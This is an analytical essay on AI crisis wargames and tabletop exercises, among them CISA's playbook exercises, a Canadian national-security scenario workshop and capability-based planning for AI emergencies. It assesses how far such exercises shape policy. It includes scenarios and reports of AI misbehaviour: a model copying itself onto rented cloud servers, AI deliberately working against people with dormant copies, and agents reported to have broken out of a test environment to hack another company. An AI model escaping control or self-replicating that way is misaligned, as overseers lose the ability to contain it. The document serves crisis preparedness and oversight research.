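Intelligence Rising was deliberately fast-paced, partly to make players conclude that AI progress might be faster than they had thought. Players who changed their minds in 2020 turned out to be right, but the evidence came from later AI systems, not from the game. A facilitator can now show players those systems directly.

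Facilitators also need outside evidence to know when a player's resistance is a mistake. Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control what happens to everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection under common misconceptions and point to the East India Company's power in the 1700s. But they concede that the players may have judged the market realistically. A facilitator who overcomes such an objection with only a vivid story persuades the player without teaching them anything.

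Telling players afterwards which events came from the rules or the dice is fair to them, but it may not undo the effect of imagining those events. Carroll's volunteers knew they had only imagined an election, yet imagining it still changed what they expected to happen. If organisers have no outside evidence for a lesson, they would do better to leave players with a question to investigate than with a higher estimate of the danger.

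## How results reach governments and AI companies

When a player leaves a game with a good question, somebody still has to act on the answer. A minister or chief executive who has played can act personally. Other players depend on an after-action report reaching someone with a budget or legal authority and persuading them to pay for something, change a rule or prepare a plan.

It is hard to show that a game influenced a decision, because people often arrive at the same idea separately. In 2025, players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots. By October 2026, Curi reported, a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI had support from both parties in Congress and from some AI companies. Someone in Congress may have heard the idea from RAND, but people wanted off switches for dangerous machines long before 2025, and shutting down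 an AI model that runs in many data centres is a different problem from stopping a robot. Better evidence would be a document that credits the game, or drafts of a rule from before and after the game.

### CISA's exercises and its playbook

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, credits its games in a document it has published. On 13 June 2024 it brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, they spent four hours working through how their organisations would share information and cooperate after a security incident involving an AI system. The law-firm blog Alston Privacy reported that the scenario included phishing messages produced with AI and attackers who trick an employee into downloading a malicious AI model.

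CISA later held a second exercise and promised, in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, to put the lessons of both into a playbook. Cisco, which took part, says the second exercise refined the playbook and included critical infrastructure operators that were already using AI. The playbook, published in January 2025, describes how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and weaknesses, and what the agency may do with the information. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in the announcement that about 150 specialists had shaped the playbook through the two exercises.

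The link between the exercises and the document is therefore well documented, but the exercises didn't cause CISA to write a playbook. A CISA official told CyberScoop in 2024 that the first exercise was part of developing a playbook that the agency already planned to release by the end of that year, so the players could change only its contents. The announcement doesn't identify any passage that they changed, and both CISA and Cisco had reason to present the exercises as useful. CISA could show whether the players changed the playbook by publishing the draft from before the second exercise alongside the final version.

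CISA had advantages that few organisers of AI games have. It ran the exercises, wrote the document and could publish it without asking anyone for money or a new law. Many participants worked for organisations that would use it. A think tank that wants a government to build a secure communications network, by contrast, has to persuade several departments and probably a legislature.

It is much less clear whether the playbook has prevented any harm, which can't be judged from the number of specialists who helped write it. For example, a bank might find a malicious AI model on its network and report it within a day, and CISA might then warn other banks before they install the same model. A few recorded cases like this would show that the playbook works, especially if companies outside the scheme took longer to hear of similar attacks.

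Easterly also promised regular updates. CISA has since archived the announcement, which is routine for old press releases and doesn't show that it has dropped the playbook. Changes at the agency are a better reason to doubt that the updates will continue. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, reported that CISA was "still recovering from major workforce cuts" in October 2026. A week later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that public discussions of the White House's new AI task force had left CISA out. Experts said that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with the companies that run critical infrastructure, some of which had taken part in CISA's second exercise.

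### When officials and lawmakers take part

On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, co-hosted it. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They considered five possible states of the world in 2030.

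In the mildest of the five scenarios, AI stops improving, and the proposed response is to promote its use and strengthen defences against cyberattack. In the second, AI is more capable and mostly obeys its users, but society depends on it too heavily. The other three involve superintelligence, with several actors each controlling one, a single actor controlling the only one, or nobody able to control it. The organisers proposed international cooperation for all three.

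*AI National Security Scenarios*, the workshop's report by Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, adds more specific recommendations. It recommends that governments limit AI systems that could help attackers cause mass casualties, and decide where to restrict the use of AI, for example in launching nuclear missiles. It also recommends that they stop any one person or faction from taking control of powerful AI, whether within a company, within a country or globally, and that no one develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the global risk tolerable.

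Officials attended the workshop and the Canadian government helped to organise it, but an effect on Canadian policy is only plausible, not documented. The summary of recommendations gives no department a task, budget or deadline, and several of the recommendations depend mainly on the US and Chinese governments. Canada could more easily act on the recommendation that other governments prepare agreements for the leading AI powers to join later. If an official began work on such an agreement after the workshop, that would be a good sign that the workshop had influenced policy.

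Outsiders may never find out whether this happened, because the participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The report came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop, even though Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that AGI or superintelligence might be only one or two years away. The officials who attended didn't have to wait for the report, which is a good reason to invite the people who will make the decisions.

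In July 2026, some members of the US Congress responded to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Congress can fund better defences and give agencies new powers, though it doesn't direct the response to a cyberattack. An exercise for lawmakers would be more likely to affect policy if they spent the last half hour drafting a budget line or a clause of a bill.

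Even if such a bill followed, the exercise might not be the reason. That same month, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", which the cartoonist Jones drew live in *Rogue AI!* (2026). A senator who now wants tighter rules for AI agents can cite the Hugging Face hack instead of an imaginary incident.

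Organisers could separate the effect of the game from the effect of the news by drawing lots. If 40 lawmakers want to play, half of them, chosen at random, could play in spring and the rest in autumn. Both halves would read the same news over the summer, so if the first half supported more bills on AI security, the game would be the likely reason. This would be better evidence than a thank-you letter from a congressional office, but with only 20 people in each half, the comparison would reliably detect only a large effect, such as 60% of the players supporting a bill against 20% of those still waiting.

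Some recommendations, if adopted, leave evidence that anyone can look for. In the RAND Europe exercises, part of a programme with the UK AI Security Institute, officials from three countries thought government contracts could make AI developers disclose more about dangerous models. A researcher could compare contracts that those governments signed before and after the exercises. New disclosure terms would not prove that the exercises influenced the contracts, but the absence of such terms after a few years would be fairly good evidence that the governments had not adopted the recommendation.

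### Preparing abilities for many crises

A government that takes every exercise seriously soon has a different list of preparations for each scenario. Choosing only those for the most likely crisis can go badly wrong. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's plans didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as they did with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against ranking AI risks by likelihood. It instead recommends that governments list the abilities they might need and prepare those that help in many different crises, as defence and disaster planners already do.

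The first step is to collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. Mengesha and colleagues cover four kinds of crisis and choose three axes for each, with two possible values on every axis. This gives eight combinations for each kind of crisis, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each combination.

| Kind of crisis | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many have access to the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't been improving itself |
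| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| Biological threat | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | Few or many have access |
| Cyber threat | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access | AI acts alone or a person approves |

The axes make planners consider cases they might otherwise neglect, such as a biological accident in an authorised laboratory. A narrow choice of cases skewed an American list of capabilities from 2007. Of the 15 scenarios it was based on, 12 were about terrorism, so the list leaned towards what a government needs after a terrorist attack.

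In one example, an AI model that a company hasn't released yet copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can work out today who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the copies. They don't need to estimate how likely the escape is to do this.

They then rate each capability in each scenario. Suppose the capability is cutting off an escaped model's computing power, and the model's copies run at one cloud company on the first day and at 20 companies in several countries by the end of the second week. The raters look for the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know about the problem, agree to act and be able to reach the target. The ratings below are invented, but the questions are from Mengesha and colleagues.

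| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet a need in this scenario? | Yes | The copies can't run without computers |
| Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | It has no power to make a cloud company disconnect a customer |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes | Nothing else stops the copies |
| How effective is it, from 1 to 3? | 3 | It ends the crisis if it reaches every copy |
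| How much harm does it do, from 1 to 3? | 2 | Other customers lose their service for a while |

What the government does with the ratings depends on its strategy. Under the rule that Mengesha and colleagues call "no-regret", a capability passes in a scenario if it meets a need, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for harm. Its overall score is:

no-regret score = scenarios in which the capability passes / all scenarios

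Cutting off computing power passes under this rule but fails under a stricter one that allows a harm score of only 1, because it harms the cloud companies' other customers. "No-regret" is therefore a fairly loose term here, and a minister might well regret a measure that passed.

So far Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and present the results as illustrations. Bringing the right institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that holds up, a government could start work on both before agreeing on a strategy.

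However, when the raters counted only measures that changed the course of a crisis, bringing institutions together met this standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI models already in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination takes few resources and almost always helps a little, so officials will be tempted to do it first and stop there. The country would then have good contacts between institutions but no power to shut down AI models.

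The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may help very little. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, meaning that the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working when needed, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At 99% each, they would all work 89% of the time. This result depends heavily on the raters' judgements. A war game could test some of them by taking one capability away and seeing whether players can respond successfully without it.

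Games could also test whether a government can improvise a measure. In the pilot, the research team judged this itself. Organisers could instead give the officials who would be on duty the story of the escaped model, and ask them to find out by telephone who can legally order a cloud company to disconnect a customer. If they had no answer after four hours, that would be better evidence than a rating, and it wouldn't matter much whether the story was likely.

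The method still requires judging what is likely. Mengesha and colleagues chose four severe kinds of crisis and, when several scenarios fitted the same combination, took the more severe one. They give every scenario equal weight, so a government that adds ten more cyberattacks to the collection will conclude that it needs more cyber defence. They acknowledge this problem, and others can at least see their axes and dispute them.

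In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) matches the response to the type of incident. If AI systems get out of control by accident, for instance because many of them interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. If an AI is deliberately working against people, he recommends planned steps that become more drastic as the danger grows, from isolating particular systems to shutting down power networks. He also says the government must eliminate the AI before reversing these steps, because copies could lie dormant on ordinary devices and restart.

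This is more useful to officials during a crisis than a list of abilities, but they first have to know which type of crisis they are in. The players in Robot Insurgency spent much of their time on this kind of question. Gruetzemacher's plan doesn't cover detection and verification, so a government that adopted it would still need to be able to investigate an unfamiliar AI quickly.

His plan is also an example of plausible but undocumented influence. Gruetzemacher helped run Intelligence Rising for years and became more worried about the future while doing so. Another plan he lists came from a RAND team led by Benjamin Boudreaux, who had co-written the report on Robot Insurgency. The games may have convinced both men that governments needed such plans. But Gruetzemacher says his framework builds on security engineering research and an earlier classification of incidents.

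### What AI companies rehearse

Outsiders can learn much less about the AI companies' rehearsals for a public revolt after a catastrophe than about CISA's exercises, because Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI said only that its exercises cover a range of scenarios. Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that the executives involved thought the most likely cause of such a catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water.

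The planners expected the Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and to try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster. They also expected a shutdown to be difficult, because the world economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure and anyone could already download many capable models. They thought through the worst cases but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives saw no chance of passing regulation at the time, but wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after the first catastrophe.

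A well-prepared bill could help prevent a second disaster, because a legislature that knows little about AI and has just seen the power fail may otherwise pass a bad law in a hurry. But the bill does nothing to prevent the first disaster, and the companies have an obvious interest in what it says. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they meant it, the public had more to gain from action before the event than after it.

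An exercise in prevention starts before the attack. Suppose a criminal is using a company's model to prepare an attack on an electricity supplier. One team plays the criminal, and another consists of the staff who would be on duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. They receive an ambiguous alert about a paying customer. The organisers record how long the staff take to notice the pattern, whether anyone present has the authority to close the account, and whether they know whom to call at the electricity supplier. If the staff take nine hours to notice the pattern and the attack needs only six, the company has found a fault that it can fix and test again the following month.

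An exercise that begins after a blackout can't reveal the fault that caused it. It might still reduce the damage, for example if engineers practise withdrawing a dangerous model from every customer at once. Practising what to tell Congress mainly protects the company, unless the advice also benefits everyone else.

Curi reports no change to a model, a product or a security measure that came out of the planning. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn, but the public explanation was a real incident. The companies may also hold exercises in prevention that they don't discuss, and OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include them. They have at least argued for prevention in public. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others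 called on governments and technology companies to act at once against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

AI companies can use war games to rehearse the commitments in their published safety frameworks. Many of these frameworks contain "if-then commitments", under which the company will take a certain measure if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Testing the model can show whether it has reached that level, but only practice can show whether the company is able to take the measure under pressure, such as when the test result is disputed and a large customer is waiting for the release.

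War games with several companies could also show how their frameworks interact. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Anthropic's framework of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures that others can verify. If a second company adopted the same condition, each would wait for the other to slow down first, and neither would slow down, although both had promised to be careful. Players might find a way out, such as stopping on the same day, monitored by the same inspector, and it would be better to discover the need for that inspector in a game than in a real standoff.

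Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a Californian law under which developers of advanced AI should identify, respond to and report loss-of-control incidents, and a European code of practice that asks them to assess and reduce the risk of such incidents. In their description, neither the law nor the code requires developers to practise their response. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, but it is difficult to judge whether a plan is easy to use without trying it.

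The agency that receives a company's report also has to be able to act on it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new reporting laws rely on the government being able to work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but don't specify how. In a joint exercise, a company could send its report at midnight and the agency could practise responding. This could reveal problems in the handover that neither can find by rehearsing alone.

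### Why good findings go unused

Secrecy prevents people from learning from each other's exercises. There are legitimate reasons for it, since a list of an electricity grid's weak points would help an attacker, and officials are more candid in private. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons. If an exercise showed that a company's staff couldn't stop an attack, and such an attack later happened, the victims' lawyers could seek the report as evidence.

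Mengesha and colleagues think the benefit of publishing which capabilities a government lacks outweighs the risk. Their scenarios come from published sources, and a hostile state could work out most of the gaps anyway. That seems right for a missing legal power, which anyone can discover by reading the law, but less so for weaknesses in the software that controls a particular dam. A company or ministry could publish the kind of failure, the promised deadline for fixing it and the result of the next test, but keep the technical details private.

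Staff turnover can undo the benefits of even a successful exercise. If a quarter of an agency's staff leave each year, only 42% of the people who played will still be there after three years. Sudden cuts do the same damage faster. *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026) reports that in August 2026, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Congress's audit office to study the cuts at CISA because Congress knew too little about them. The playbook survives such losses better than the players' memories do, but a company that follows it still needs someone at the agency to respond.

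Regular short exercises for new staff would help more than one large event. Giving each task to an office instead of an interested attendee would also help. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance. They found that Britain's Cabinet Office had led a national assessment of response capabilities in 2026, but that no body was responsible for working out what the whole government would need for AI. In such a country, every department can reasonably assume that a recommendation addressed to "government" is another department's responsibility.

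Most recommendations, like those in Robot Insurgency, also lack cost estimates. Organisers could invite a budget official and end the game with three or four requests, each with a rough cost, a responsible office and something that office would give up to pay for it. This would rule out some requests and give the rest a better chance of being included in a real budget.

The hardest obstacle to see from outside is a sponsor who has decided in advance what the players should conclude. Goldblum and Reddie warned that a sponsor could use umpires to steer a game, but choosing the scenario is often enough. An AI company that wants a particular law could run a game about a disaster that the law would have prevented and invite members of Congress to play. They might then decide for themselves that the law is needed, even if every player is sincere and the umpires rule fairly.

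A mild form of the problem can arise without bad intent. CIGI ran the Ottawa workshop through a programme it had created to advance the international governance of AI. The organisers sent participants a background paper with the scenarios, three of the five scenarios pointed to international cooperation, and the final report recommended it. The recommendation may be sound, and the arguments for it don't depend on the workshop. But a minister shouldn't treat the workshop as separate evidence for it, because it is hard to see how the workshop could have produced the opposite advice.

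Sponsors can protect themselves from this suspicion with little effort. Before the exercise, they could write down the recommendations they expect to make and leave the list with someone outside the organisation. Afterwards, they could publish it alongside the actual recommendations. If the two lists were identical, the exercise might still have trained the players or won over some officials, but it would have given the sponsor no reason to be more confident in the recommendations. If an expected recommendation were missing, or the players had added one the sponsor disliked, a minister would know to read about that change first.
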